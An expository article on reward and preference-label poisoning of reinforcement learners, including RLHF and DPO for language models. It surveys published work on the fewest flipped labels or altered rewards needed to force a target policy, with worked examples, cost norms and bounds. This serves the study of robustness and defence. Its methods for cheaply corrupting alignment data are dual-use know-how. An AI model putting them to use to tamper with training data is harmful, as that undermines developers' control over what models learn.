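# How few training labels or rewards must be corrupted to change what a reinforcement learner learns

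## What the learner trains on and what the attacker can alter

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent interacts with an environment and works out a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximises its reward (NIST, 2025). The rewards may come from a programmer's formula, from a log of past events or, for the language models behind chatbots, from people who choose the better of two answers. Anyone who can alter the recorded rewards or comparisons can alter what the system learns. Security researchers call such tampering data poisoning.

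A training method's robustness to poisoning can be measured by the smallest number of records an attacker must change for the attack to work. A first attempt at an attack often changes more than that. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) shows how to take an existing attack on human judgments and reduce the number of altered judgments while aiming for the same result. How the learner uses its data explains why such reductions are possible.

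### States, actions, rewards and value

At each step, a reinforcement learner is in some state, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to the next state. Its policy assigns an action to every state or, in a language model, a probability to every possible response. Because an action also affects which rewards the learner can get later, the learner ranks actions by value, which is the immediate reward plus all later rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 once for every step of delay.

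*Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2019) gives an example small enough to check by hand. It has two states, A and B, and two actions, stay and move. The reward is 1 for staying and 0 for moving, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. A learner that stays forever collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, while one that moves once and then stays collects 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. Staying is therefore the best action in both states. The learner's whole training set is four records, each listing a state, an action, a reward and the next state: (A, stay, 1, A), (A, move, 0, B), (B, stay, 1, B) and (B, move, 0, A).

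Suppose an attacker wants the learner always to move. (The policy an attacker wants is the target policy.) The attacker can achieve this by changing one record, raising the reward for moving out of A from 0 to 5. A learner that keeps moving then collects 5 on every second step, which is worth about 26.3 starting from A and 23.7 starting from B. Staying put for one step first is worth only 24.7 and 22.3. Moving is therefore better in both states, even in B, where the record for moving still shows a reward of 0, because moving leads back to A. The attacker could instead swap the rewards, so that moving earns 1 and staying earns 0. That attack changes all four records, but the changes total 4 rather than 5, so which attack is smaller depends on whether one counts the records or adds up the changes.

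The learner in this example trains on a stored file, without acting while it learns. It estimates where each action leads and the average reward for taking it, then computes the best policy for the environment it has estimated. This is called batch or offline learning. An online learner gathers its records by acting, so its current policy determines what data it sees next. When the data is a stored file, the attacker can study all of it, plan the changes together and make them at once. With an online learner, the attacker has to corrupt rewards as they arrive, without knowing what comes next, but each corruption can also steer the learner away from experience that would have corrected the resulting error.

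Ma and colleagues distinguish poisoning, which changes the policy a learner acquires, from two similar practices. The first is tampering with a finished system, for example by changing pixels in Pong so that a trained player misreads the screen and moves the wrong way. This leaves the player's policy unchanged. The second is reward shaping, in which designers adjust rewards, as they often do, so that a learner reaches the same best policy sooner.

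### Preference data and the reward model

A formula that scores answers to arbitrary questions is hard to write, so developers of language models collect comparisons between answers instead. Comparisons are often easier to obtain than expert-written answers (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023, *Direct Preference Optimization*). One item of preference data consists of a prompt x, two responses y and z, and a label w, which is +1 if the annotator preferred y and −1 if the annotator preferred z. A label flip reverses the sign of w and leaves the prompt and both responses unchanged.

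Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these labels in two stages. In the first, developers fit a reward model, which gives each response a score r(x,y). The link between scores and labels is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

P(y preferred to z | x) = σ(r(x,y) − r(x,z)), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The function σ, the sigmoid, turns any number into a probability. Two responses with equal scores give 0.5, and a lead of 2 points for y gives about 0.88. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded labels most probable, which means minimising the loss

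L(r) = −Σ log σ(w · (r(x,y) − r(x,z))),

where the sum runs over all comparisons. If y leads by 2 points and the label agrees, that comparison adds about 0.13 to the loss. If someone flips the label, it adds 2.13, and the training can reduce this only by lowering y's score relative to z's. Other comparisons pull the scores too, and the result is a compromise among all of them.

Kusaka and colleagues analyse a reward model made by replacing the last layer of a language model. The remaining layers convert a prompt and response into a vector of numbers, called features. The new final layer multiplies the features by learned weights and adds up the products to give a score. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, so the two responses in a comparison affect training only through their feature difference, which is one response's vector minus the other's. Developers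 sometimes train only the final weights (fixed features) and sometimes the whole network (trained features). This distinction matters because Kusaka and colleagues assume fixed features when they prove their bounds on how many labels an attacker must flip.

### From reward to policy

The second stage of RLHF trains the policy π to score well without straying too far from a reference policy π_ref, usually the same language model before this stage. For each prompt it maximises

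E[r(x,y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where E is the average over the responses that π produces. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution departs from another and is zero only when they coincide. The number τ sets the price of departing. Rafailov and colleagues explain the penalty by the limits of the reward model, which is accurate only near the kind of text it was trained on, and by the need to keep the responses varied.

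The problem has an exact solution:

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/τ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, put this definition back into the objective, which becomes τ log Z(x) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_r). The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive, and it reaches zero exactly when π equals π_r. So if two responses start out equally likely and one leads by a single point, its probability rises to 73% when τ is 1 and to 98% when τ is 0.25. A corrupted reward of a given size does more to the policy when τ is small.

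Under the formula, adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt changes neither the predicted labels nor the policy, as Rafailov and colleagues prove. Many reward functions therefore lead to the target policy, and the attacker needs to induce only one of them. Some policies cannot be reached, however, and Kusaka and colleagues restrict the target to policies that are optimal for some reward the model can represent.

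### Why DPO reaches the same optimum

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, does without a separate reward model. Take the logarithm of the solution above and solve for the reward:

r(x,y) = τ log(π_r(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + τ log Z(x).

Z(x) is expensive to compute, because it sums over every possible response, but it is the same for all responses to a prompt. The Bradley–Terry model subtracts the scores of two responses to one prompt, and Z(x) cancels. Putting what remains into the loss for the reward model gives a loss for the policy:

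L(π) = −Σ log σ(w · τ · [log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − log(π(z|x)/π_ref(z|x))]).

This loss is the RLHF reward loss written in terms of the policy instead of the reward function. Each reward function corresponds to exactly one policy, and two reward functions share a policy only if they differ by a constant for each prompt. A reward function therefore minimises the reward loss exactly when its policy minimises this one.

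The argument assumes that the models can represent the reward and the policy in question. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows that RLHF and DPO do equally well when data is unlimited and the models can represent the true reward and the best policy. If the policy model is too limited, RLHF does at least as well as DPO and sometimes better; if only the reward model is too limited, DPO has the advantage. Such mismatches occur in practice. The paper cites a 2022 system that paired a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy. The methods can also differ when data is limited, because RLHF can need far fewer comparisons than DPO to estimate a reward that depends on only a few features out of many. The number of flips calculated for one method is therefore a useful estimate for the other, but it may not be accurate.

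### What the attacker can change

An attacker may have any of four powers over this process.

- Changing rewards: the attacker overwrites the numbers in the records, as in the two-state example, and leaves states and actions alone.
- Flipping labels: the attacker reverses some of the recorded preferences.
- Adding new examples: the attacker writes prompts, responses and labels of their own and appends them to the dataset.
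- Changing the environment: the attacker alters what follows from an action, so that staying in A might, say, land the learner in B. *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (2020) belongs to this line of work.

The attacks considered here change rewards or flip labels. Changing rewards gives an attacker more power, because a reward can take any value while a label has only two settings. Ma and colleagues prove that if the learner keeps a table of all states and actions, and each state-action pair occurs at least once in the data, an attacker can make it learn any target policy by changing rewards. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, note that an attacker who flips labels can use only the comparisons already in the dataset, and that deciding whether some set of flips reaches a given target is computationally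 hard in general. An attacker who adds examples is not limited to existing comparisons, but Yang and colleagues cite a result by Nika and colleagues that the number of added pairs needed to mislead offline RLHF grows in proportion to the size of the original dataset.

Surveys of poisoning across machine learning classify attacks in a similar way. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, distinguish attacks that alter labels, attacks that alter inputs while keeping the labels correct, and attacks that do both or invent whole samples.

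The typical label flipper is a malicious annotator. Developers hire annotators to read a prompt and two responses and record which response is better. A malicious annotator can record the wrong answer but can't edit the responses. Kusaka and colleagues call this arguably the most realistic threat at the preference stage. However, they analyse a stronger attacker, who they assume has access to the entire labelled dataset and can flip any label in it. An annotator who sees only some of the comparisons has fewer labels to choose from, and may have to flip more of them or fail altogether.

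### What the attacker knows

NIST calls an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data, architecture and settings. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system and may only be able to send queries and read the replies. Grey-box attacks lie in between. Ma and colleagues assume a nearly white-box attacker, who has the original data and knows how the learner will use it to estimate its environment.

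Hiding a model's parameters from an attacker gives only limited protection. Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*, observe that an attacker without access to the parameters could train a substitute model on whatever data are available and use it to choose which labels to corrupt. They also repeat an old rule of computer security, that a defence should not depend on secrecy. The white-box assumption, that the attacker knows the parameters, is the natural one for studying the least corruption an attack needs, because an attacker who knows less may match that minimum with luck but cannot go below it.

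### Where label flipping came from

NIST dates the first poisoning attacks to 2006, against software that generates computer worm signatures, and to 2008, against spam filters. Early research on flipped labels focused on support vector machines (SVMs), classifiers that separate two classes of examples by a boundary with as wide a margin as possible. *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* (2011), by Biggio and colleagues, showed that an adversary who controls some of the training data can subvert an SVM, and proposed a correction to make it more robust. The better-known *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012), by Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, instead inserted specially crafted new points into the training data.

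Also in 2012, Xiao, Xiao and Eckert's *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines* formalized label flipping as the problem of finding the flips that make the trained classifier err most, given a weight for each label and a limit on the total weight flipped. Finding an exact answer was impractical. They let a program search for the best 20 flips among 300 labels, more than 7 × 10^30 combinations, and stopped it after a month. On two artificial datasets of 100 training examples, 20 flips chosen by their approximate method raised the error of an SVM with a curved boundary from 3.2% to 32.4% and from 5.1% to 40.8%, whereas 20 random flips hardly changed it. Xiao and colleagues concluded that defences designed for random mistakes may be too optimistic. The same caution applies to preference data, where honest disagreement is common.

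They also asked what share of the labels an attacker must flip to reduce an SVM's accuracy to chance. The share varied greatly between datasets. For SVMs with a straight boundary, it stayed roughly constant as the training set grew, so the number of flips needed rose in proportion to the data. For SVMs with a curved boundary, the share also rose as the training set grew.

Flipping preference labels resembles this attack but differs in two ways. Xiao and colleagues' adversary tries to cause errors of any kind, while the attacker in the work on minimum cost tries to make the learner adopt one particular policy. Also, a preference label compares two responses, so flipping it changes the learned reward through the difference between their features. Two comparisons of quite different texts can have nearly the same feature difference, and flipping either label then has almost the same effect.

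## How corruption is counted and what counts as success

As the two-state example showed, which of two attacks costs less depends on how one measures change. A comparison also needs a common test of success, because a learner that only just prefers moving and one that strongly prefers it could both count as having the target policy. Given a measure and a test, the attacker's problem is to

minimise cost(D, D′) subject to train(D′) ∈ S.

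D is the original data, D′ is the altered data, and train(D′) is the reward function or policy that the learner gets from training on D′. S is the set of results the attacker accepts.

### Training sits inside the attack

The problem contains two searches, one nested in the other. The learner looks for the reward function or policy that best fits its data, and the attacker looks for the cheapest data that will bring the learner's search to a result in S. Mathematicians call this a bi-level problem. Ma and colleagues write the version for a stored file of rewards as

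minimise ‖r − r⁰‖

subject to R̂ = argmin_R Σ (r_t − R(s_t, a_t))²

and π† is the only optimal policy under R̂.

Here r⁰ lists the original rewards, r lists the altered ones, R̂ is the learner's estimate of the reward function, and π† is the target policy. The bars stand for the attacker's chosen measure of size.

There are too many possible sets of flips for the attacker to train on every corrupted dataset D′ and keep the one that works with the least corruption, as Xiao and colleagues found when they abandoned a month-long search. The shortcut depends on how the learner trains. If it only averages the rewards for each action, the attacker can replace the inner search, which is training, with the formula for an average. If it minimises a smooth, bowl-shaped loss, the attacker can replace training with the condition that the loss has zero slope at the target, as Yang and colleagues do for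 DPO.

The smallest number of labels an attacker must corrupt is hard to calculate for neural networks. *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives three reasons. Labels are discrete, so an attacker cannot adjust them in small steps. The standard way to calculate how a change in the data affects training requires inverting a matrix with one row and one column per model parameter. The outcome also depends on the network's random starting point. The paper therefore uses approximate methods, and a successful attack found with them shows only that the minimum is no higher than the number of labels it corrupted. The true minimum could be much lower, and only a proof can show that no attack succeeds with fewer than a given number.

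Wu, Wang and colleagues also study the reverse problem, as Xiao and colleagues did for SVMs. They fix a budget of flips and look for the largest effect within it. The minimum cost is the smallest budget at which that effect meets the attacker's test.

### Four measures of change

Write d_i for the change to entry i, that is, its altered value minus its original value. Four measures are common:

- ℓ0, the number of entries that change at all;
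- ℓ1, the total change, Σ|d_i|;
- ℓ2, the Euclidean change, √(Σd_i²);
- ℓ∞, the largest single change, max|d_i|.

The right measure of corruption depends on what limits the attacker. Wu, Wang and colleagues count flipped labels, because an attacker can create only so many fake accounts or pay only so many annotators. *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* notes that researchers usually use the ℓ∞ norm when the attacker alters an environment once, before the learner plans. It recommends the ℓ1 norm when the learner is still acting, because the attacker's changes then add up over the steps.

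A small example shows how far the measures can diverge. Suppose there is one state with two actions, A and B. The data contain 60 entries for A, each with reward 1, and 40 for B, each with reward 0. The learner picks the action with the higher average reward. The attacker wants B to lead by at least 0.2, so B's average minus A's must rise by at least 1.2, from −1 to 0.2 or more.

One altered entry is enough. Raising a single B reward by 48 lifts B's average by 48/40 = 1.2. The attacker could also spread the change over many entries:

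| Attack | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise one B entry by 48 | 1 | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| Raise every B entry by 1.2 | 40 | 48 | 7.59 | 1.2 |
| Raise every B entry by 0.72 and lower every A entry by 0.48 | 100 | 57.6 | 5.88 | 0.72 |
| Raise every B entry by 0.6 and lower every A entry by 0.6 | 100 | 60 | 6 | 0.6 |
| Raise all 40 B entries to 1 and lower 12 A entries to 0 | 52 | 52 | 7.21 | 1 |

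The smallest possible total change is 48. Adding 1 to a B entry moves the difference by 1/40, while subtracting 1 from an A entry moves it by only 1/60, so the attacker minimises the total by changing only B entries. The total is 48 whether the attacker changes one B entry or all forty. The Euclidean measure squares each change, which penalises large ones, so reaching its minimum of 5.88 requires changing all 100 entries. Changing every entry by 0.6 minimises the largest single change.

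### The permitted range

Now suppose every reward has to stay between 0 and 1, so the attacker can no longer raise one by 48. Raising all 40 B entries to 1 only brings B level with A. The attacker has to make up the remaining 0.2 by lowering A's average to 0.8, which takes changing 12 of its 60 entries to 0. No attack with fewer than 52 changes works, because B entries have the most effect and the attacker has already used all of them.

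Limiting rewards to between 0 and 1 raises the minimum number of corrupted rewards from 1 to 52, but raises the minimum total change only from 48 to 52. The minimum Euclidean change and the minimum largest change stay the same, because the attacks that achieve them already keep every reward in that range. If rewards can go up to 2, the minimum count is 24, and if they can go up to 10, it is 5. An analyst could therefore correctly report that this attack requires corrupting one record or 52% of the data, depending on the permitted range, so such a figure is meaningful only when given with its measure and that range.

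The range also determines whether an attack is possible. *Reward-Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2022) studies a general form of this problem, with several learners and rewards between −b and b. An attack exists whenever the margin is at most 2b, because the attacker can set every reward for the target action to b and all the others to −b. In the example, the range has width 1, so the largest possible margin is 1, and reaching it requires changing all 100 entries. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2020) shows that limiting the size of each change can make success impossible against learners that are still acting. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) identifies target policies that no attacker can force unless the total corruption grows as fast as the length of training.

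### Larger datasets and different units

Dataset size affects the measures differently too. If the example had ten copies of every entry, A would have 600 entries and B would have 400. Without limits on rewards, the minimum total change rises tenfold to 480, the minimum Euclidean change rises by a factor of √10 to about 18.6, and the minimum largest change is still 0.6. Altering one entry is still enough, but it must now rise by 480. If rewards have to stay between 0 and 1, the attacker must change 520 entries, again 52% of the data. Ma and colleagues prove a general version for learners that keep a table of states and actions. With T records and a given gap in value to overcome, the minimum change grows at most in proportion to T under ℓ1 and to √T under ℓ2, and has a constant upper bound under ℓ∞.

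Counting changes to the environment instead of changes to records removes this growth. *Policy Teaching* adds up one reward change per state-action pair, so moving B's reward from 0 to 1.2 counts as 1.2 whether the learner has seen B 40 times or 400.

Ma and colleagues also ran the same attack under two measures of size. Their learner steers a simulated vehicle towards a fixed point, using 400 recorded rewards, and the attacker wants it to head for a different point. Both versions of the attack worked. Minimising the ℓ2 (Euclidean) size of the changes gave 0.73, made up of very small changes. Minimising the ℓ1 size, which is the sum of the absolute changes, gave 5.44, with changes to only 10 of the 400 rewards. The two figures can't be compared directly because they measure size differently. The ten changes have a Euclidean size of at least 5.44/√10, or about 1.72, so the ℓ1 attack is larger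 by the Euclidean measure but alters far fewer rewards. Percentages don't settle which attack is smaller either. The ℓ2 attack is 0.65% of the Euclidean size of the original rewards and the ℓ1 attack is 0.26% of their total absolute size, which reverses the order.

### Why the measures agree for labels

The choice of norm matters less for preference labels. A label is +1 or −1, so every flip changes it by 2. An attack that flips k labels therefore has an ℓ0 norm of k, an ℓ1 norm of 2k and an ℓ2 norm of 2√k, and the attack with the fewest flips is the smallest by all three. The ℓ∞ norm, which measures the largest single change, is 2 for every attack, so it can't be used to rank them.

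The same number of flipped labels can give totals that differ by a factor of two. Kusaka and colleagues define the cost of an attack on actual labels as Σ|w_i − w_i^A|, where w_i and w_i^A are the label before and after the attack. This sum is twice the number of flips. Wu, Wang and colleagues code the two preferences as 0 and 1, so their total equals the number of flips.

ℓ0 and ℓ1 can differ when labels are probabilities. In their proofs, Kusaka and colleagues let the attacker set the probability that each label favours y to any value between 0 and 1, and they measure the attack by adding up the changes in probability. This ℓ1 total is 1 whether the attacker lowers the probability by 0.1 in ten comparisons or from 1 to 0 in one, but the ℓ0 count is ten in the first case and one in the second. If ten annotators judge each comparison, both attacks amount to ten changed votes. If only one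 annotator judges each comparison, a change of 0.1 doesn't correspond to any actual set of labels.

Attacks that add data need a different unit from attacks that flip labels. In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) count the comparisons an attacker adds, with the original labels left unchanged. A hundred added comparisons are not the same amount of corruption as a hundred flipped labels, even if they produce the same policy.

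### When an attack has succeeded

The 60/40 example required B to lead by a margin of 0.2. Without a margin, there is no smallest increase that puts B ahead. Raising a single B entry by 40 produces a tie, raising it by 40.1 or 40.01 puts B ahead, and a still smaller increase always works too. Ma and colleagues therefore require the target action in every state to be worth at least ε more than any other action. Their minimum may therefore be higher than what an attacker strictly needs. In the example with rewards between 0 and 1, altering 41 entries is enough to put B ahead, but a lead of 0.2 takes 52.

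Authors also measure the margin on different scales. *Policy Teaching* applies ε to a policy's overall score, which weights the reward in each state by how often the agent is there. If the agent spends 1% of its time in some state, a margin of 0.1 in the score requires the target action to be worth 10 more than the alternatives in that state. Wu, McMahan and colleagues also allow for cautious learners, which treat each average as uncertain. The attacker then has to make the target action's lowest plausible value exceed every other action's highest plausible value by at least the margin. If both averages in the example are uncertain by 0.1 either way, B's average has to lead by 0.4, and the number of altered entries rises from 52 to 64.

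For preference data, Kusaka and colleagues count corruption as successful only if every reward function that best fits the altered labels leads to exactly the target policy. This is often impossible when only whole labels can be altered.

Suppose eight annotators compare two responses, y and z, and two prefer y. Suppose also that the reference policy chooses each response half the time, τ is 1, and no other data affect the scores. The Bradley–Terry fit then makes the trained policy choose y with a probability equal to y's share of the votes, here 25%. An attacker cannot make this probability exactly 70% by changing votes, because five votes for y give 62.5% and six give 75%.

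Yang and colleagues and Nika and colleagues instead accept any learned policy whose ℓ1 distance from the target, the sum of the absolute differences in probability, is at most a tolerance ε. For the eight annotators, five votes leave a distance of 0.15 and six leave 0.1, so a tolerance of 0.15 takes three flips and a tolerance of 0.1 takes four. No attack succeeds at 0.05. Raising this ε makes success easier, which is the opposite of what raising the margin ε does. Nika and colleagues also weight each prompt by how often it occurs. Being completely wrong on a prompt that makes up 1% of the total adds only 0.02 to the distance, so such a policy can still pass a test with a tolerance of 0.05.

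Other researchers measure a shift in behaviour without setting a target policy. For a learner that is still acting, *Policy Teaching* records the share of steps on which the learner's action differs from the one the attacker wants. Wu, Wang and colleagues let the attacker promote a chosen set of responses, and measure how often the learned reward model scores them at least as high as other responses drawn from the same source. The attacker can also try to demote responses by making that frequency as low as possible. On safety data for a language model, Wu, Wang and colleagues report a success rate of nearly 100% at promoting responses after poisoning 0.3% of the comparisons. Many different reward models would meet that goal, however, and making the model adopt one exact policy is a narrower goal that could take many more flips.

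## The cheapest change to rewards in a stored dataset or known environment

If a learner keeps a table of states and actions, an attacker can often calculate exactly the smallest change to its rewards needed to change what it learns. Ma and colleagues do this for a stored dataset. Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, do it for an environment whose rewards and transitions the attacker knows. Both treat the attack as a convex problem, where any solution that small adjustments can't improve is the best one overall. For learners built on neural networks, researchers have mostly had to rely on experiments.

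### Turning two searches into one

From the average recorded rewards R̂(s,a), the table learner computes Q(s,a), the value of taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards:

Q(s,a) = R̂(s,a) + γ Σ P̂(s′|s,a) · max Q(s′,a′).

P̂ is the learner's estimate of where each action leads, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state s′. This maximum makes the attacker's problem awkward, because it isn't a linear function of the rewards. But the attacker has already decided which action should be best in every state. Ma and colleagues therefore put the target action in place of the maximum and add a condition that makes it the best action:

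minimise ‖r − r⁰‖

subject to Q(s,a) = R̂(s,a) + γ Σ P̂(s′|s,a) · Q(s′,π†(s′)) for every s and a,

and Q(s,π†(s)) ≥ Q(s,a) + ε for every s and every a other than π†(s).

All the conditions are now linear in the altered rewards r, so standard software can find the smallest possible change under ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞. It isn't guaranteed to find the minimum under ℓ0, the number of altered records, because ℓ0 isn't convex.

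In the two-state example, suppose the attacker wants moving to be worth at least 1 more than staying. The increases in the rewards for moving and the decreases in the rewards for staying must then add up to at least 4. Swapping the rewards for the two actions achieves this minimum total and also the smallest Euclidean change, 2. Lowering the two rewards for staying from 1 to −1 also gives a total of 4, but alters only two records. The attacker can alter just one record by raising the reward for moving out of A to about 4.22, but the total change is then slightly above the minimum.

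Ma and colleagues prove that some attack always exists by choosing the values first and then finding rewards that produce them. If every target action has value ε and every other action has value 0, the rewards must be (1 − γ)ε for target actions and −γε for the rest. In the example, moving would earn 0.1 and staying −0.9. This attack works, but its Euclidean size of 2.69 is not the smallest possible. The proof also assumes that the attacker can set rewards to any number.

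### Estimating the cost from clean data

Let Δ be the largest shortfall of the target action in any state, measured against the best alternative and including the margin ε. If the target action already leads by ε everywhere, Δ is zero. Ma and colleagues prove that the minimum cost under the ℓp norm lies between

½(1 − γ) · Δ · m^(1/p) and ½(1 + γ) · Δ · T^(1/p),

where T is the number of records and m is the number for the rarest state-action pair. A developer can compute both limits from clean data without solving the attacker's problem.

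The upper limit comes from an attack that raises the value of every target action by Δ/2 and lowers every other value by Δ/2. This closes the largest gap, and no reward has to change by more than (1 + γ)Δ/2. The lower limit comes from the state with the largest gap, where any successful attack must either raise the target action's value or lower the rival's by at least Δ/2. A reward collected at every step adds 1/(1 − γ) times its size to the value, so changing some average reward by only (1 − γ)Δ/2 could change the value by Δ/2. To shift that average, the attacker has to change the records behind it, and there are at least m of them.

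The lower and upper limits can be far apart. In the two-state example, staying is worth 10 and moving is worth 9, so with a margin of 1 the gap Δ is 2. The limits on the Euclidean change are 0.1 and 3.8, and the true minimum is 2. Even if every state-action pair had the same number of records, the factors (1 + γ) and (1 − γ) alone would make the upper limit 19 times the lower one when γ is 0.9, and 199 times when γ is 0.99.

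### A controller instead of a table

Ma and colleagues also attack a linear quadratic regulator, a standard engineering controller that steers their simulated vehicle. The learner models the next state as a linear function of the current state and action, plus noise, and the penalty at each step as a quadratic function of the current state and action. It estimates these functions from its data. The best policy under this model is always linear, meaning that the action is a fixed matrix times the state, plus a constant.

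This limits which policies the attacker can target, because some linear policies are not optimal under any permitted penalty. Ma and colleagues start with a penalty that would send the vehicle where the attacker wants, then use the optimal policy under that penalty as the target.

The learner also restricts its estimates, for example by requiring a positive penalty on control effort, and this makes the training step harder to replace with simple conditions. Ma and colleagues simplify the problem by accepting only altered data whose best unrestricted fit already obeys the restrictions. This rules out some attacks that would work. Suppose a learner must estimate a number that can't be negative, and the best unrestricted fit is −3. The learner would estimate 0, so an attacker who wanted 0 would succeed, but the simplified problem excludes these data. The simplified problem is convex, but its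 solution may change the data more than necessary, so the two vehicle attacks may not be the smallest possible.

### When the attacker knows the environment

Rakhsha and colleagues study an agent that plans in a given environment instead of estimating one from records. The attacker changes the reward function before the agent plans. The agent maximises its average reward per step, so the score of a policy π is

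ρ(π) = Σ μ_π(s) · R(s,π(s)),

where μ_π(s) is the share of its time that the agent spends in state s in the long run. The proofs assume that the agent keeps returning to every state whatever its policy.

The two-state example violates this assumption because an agent that always stays in A never sees B. Suppose each action fails 10% of the time, so that an agent trying to stay sometimes moves, and vice versa. The rewards are still 1 for choosing to stay and 0 for choosing to move. The attacker's target policy, always moving, scores 0.

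Rakhsha and colleagues call a target policy ε-robust optimal if its score is at least ε higher than that of every other policy that assigns one fixed action to each state. They prove that it is enough to compare the target with its neighbours, the policies that differ from it in exactly one state. With 100 states and two actions, this means checking 100 policies instead of about 1.27 × 10^30.

The proof has two steps. First, suppose the target beats all its neighbours. A neighbour's shortfall is the share of time it spends in the state where it differs from the target, multiplied by how much worse its action is there. The agent visits every state, so the target's action must be better than every alternative in every state. Any other policy's shortfall is a weighted sum of these differences in action quality, so the target beats all other policies, though not necessarily by ε.

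The second step covers any policy that differs from the target in several states. Because the target is better overall, switching to the target's action in at least one of those states improves the policy. Repeating such switches until only one difference remains produces a neighbour of the target. The score never falls during this process, so the original policy scores no higher than that neighbour. The target beats the neighbour by at least ε, so it also beats the original policy by at least ε.

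Changing only the rewards does not affect how much time each policy spends in each state, so each policy's score is a linear function of the rewards. Each neighbouring policy therefore adds one linear condition, and the attacker solves a convex problem to find the smallest reward changes that meet all the conditions. Rakhsha and colleagues solved it in about 0.01 seconds for an environment with four states and 0.83 seconds for one with 100. One defence assumes that the attacker solves this problem.

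### Why changing rewards is always enough

In the modified example, the neighbour that stays in A and moves in B collects the reward for staying in A on 90% of its steps and scores 0.9. If the attacker wants a margin of 0.1, this score has to fall by 1, to −0.1. Lowering the reward for staying in A by 1/0.9, or about 1.11, is enough. The same change works in B. The policy that always stays then scores about −0.11, which is also at least 0.1 below the target, although the attacker never checked that policy.

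Rakhsha and colleagues use this construction in general. For every action outside the target policy, they lower the reward by

χ(s,a) = max(0, ρ(neighbour) − ρ(target) + ε) / μ_neighbour(s).

The target policy's own rewards don't change, so its score stays the same, and every neighbour then scores at least ε lower. An attack therefore exists for every target policy if rewards can fall far enough. Changing only where actions lead doesn't always work. For instance, if every action earns the same reward in every state, all policies score the same wherever the actions lead.

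The smallest attack that works can be no larger than this one, whose size depends on how far the target trails its neighbours, on the margin, and on how much time each neighbour spends in the state where it differs from the target. Smaller attacks may exist, because this one leaves the target's rewards unchanged. In the example, it lowers both rewards for staying by 1.11. If the attacker instead lowers these by 0.56 and raises both rewards for moving by 0.56, the largest single change is half as big. The total is still about 2.22, the minimum under ℓ1. Rakhsha and colleagues also found in simulations that attacks free to change any reward could be much smaller. But if the learner is still acting, the attacker has a reason to leave the target's rewards unchanged, since the learner keeps collecting them.

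The lower limit is (α/2) · max χ(s,a), where α measures how much the possible next states of different state-action pairs overlap. α is 1 if the next state doesn't depend on the current state or action, and 0 if there are two state-action pairs that can never lead to the same next state. In the example, α is 0.2 and the largest single change must be at least 0.56, which lies between the lower limit of 0.11 and the upper limit of 1.11. When α is 0, the lower limit is also 0 and gives a defender no assurance.

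The longer version of the paper, *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks*, also covers discounted rewards. Its lower bound contains the term 1 − γ, so it stays above zero even if α is 0, as long as some neighbour initially scores higher than the target. The paper also covers attacks that change rewards and transitions together. This can reduce the total change needed, but in general the problem is no longer convex.

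### Many small changes or a few large ones

In the example with 60 entries for A and 40 for B, the smallest Euclidean attack changed every entry, while changing a single entry was enough for the smallest total. The same pattern holds more generally. Suppose an attack succeeds when

Σ g_i · d_i ≥ c,

where d_i is the change to reward i and g_i is the effect of changing that reward by one unit. Under ℓ2, the best attack changes every reward that has any effect, in proportion to g_i. That is why the Euclidean attack in the example changed B entries one and a half times as much as A entries.

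Under ℓ1, an attacker with one condition to meet can put the whole change into one of the rewards with the greatest effect. If there are several conditions, a standard result about linear programs implies that at least one attack with the smallest total change alters no more rewards than there are conditions. For a table learner with S states and A actions, that is at most S(A − 1) records, however large the dataset. Other attacks with the same total may alter many more, as in the two-state example. The limit assumes that rewards can take any value.

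In an example from Ma and colleagues, an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal. Most steps give a reward of −1, entering certain cells gives −10, and reaching the goal gives 2. The agent then stays at the goal and receives nothing more. The attacker wants it to take a shorter route through two of the −10 cells. The ℓ2 attack raises rewards along that route and lowers them along the original one, with a Euclidean size of 2.64. The ℓ1 attack changes a single reward, adding 3.27 to one action at the goal. Because the agent can repeat that action forever, arriving sooner becomes worth the two penalties. In a second grid, the ℓ1 attack changed 12 of 124 rewards.

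### When the attacker doesn't know the learner

All these calculations depend on knowing how the learner turns rewards into a policy. Xu, Gumaste and Singh (2024), in *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack Against Offline Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the attacker has the dataset but doesn't know the learning algorithm. Their attacker wants the learned policy to perform badly and has no particular target policy. They also object that Ma and colleagues' learner finds the best policy in its whole estimated environment, whereas modern offline learners are pessimistic, meaning that they avoid behaviour the data don't cover. Xu and colleagues therefore assume only that the learner finds a policy within a small δ of the best one the data support.

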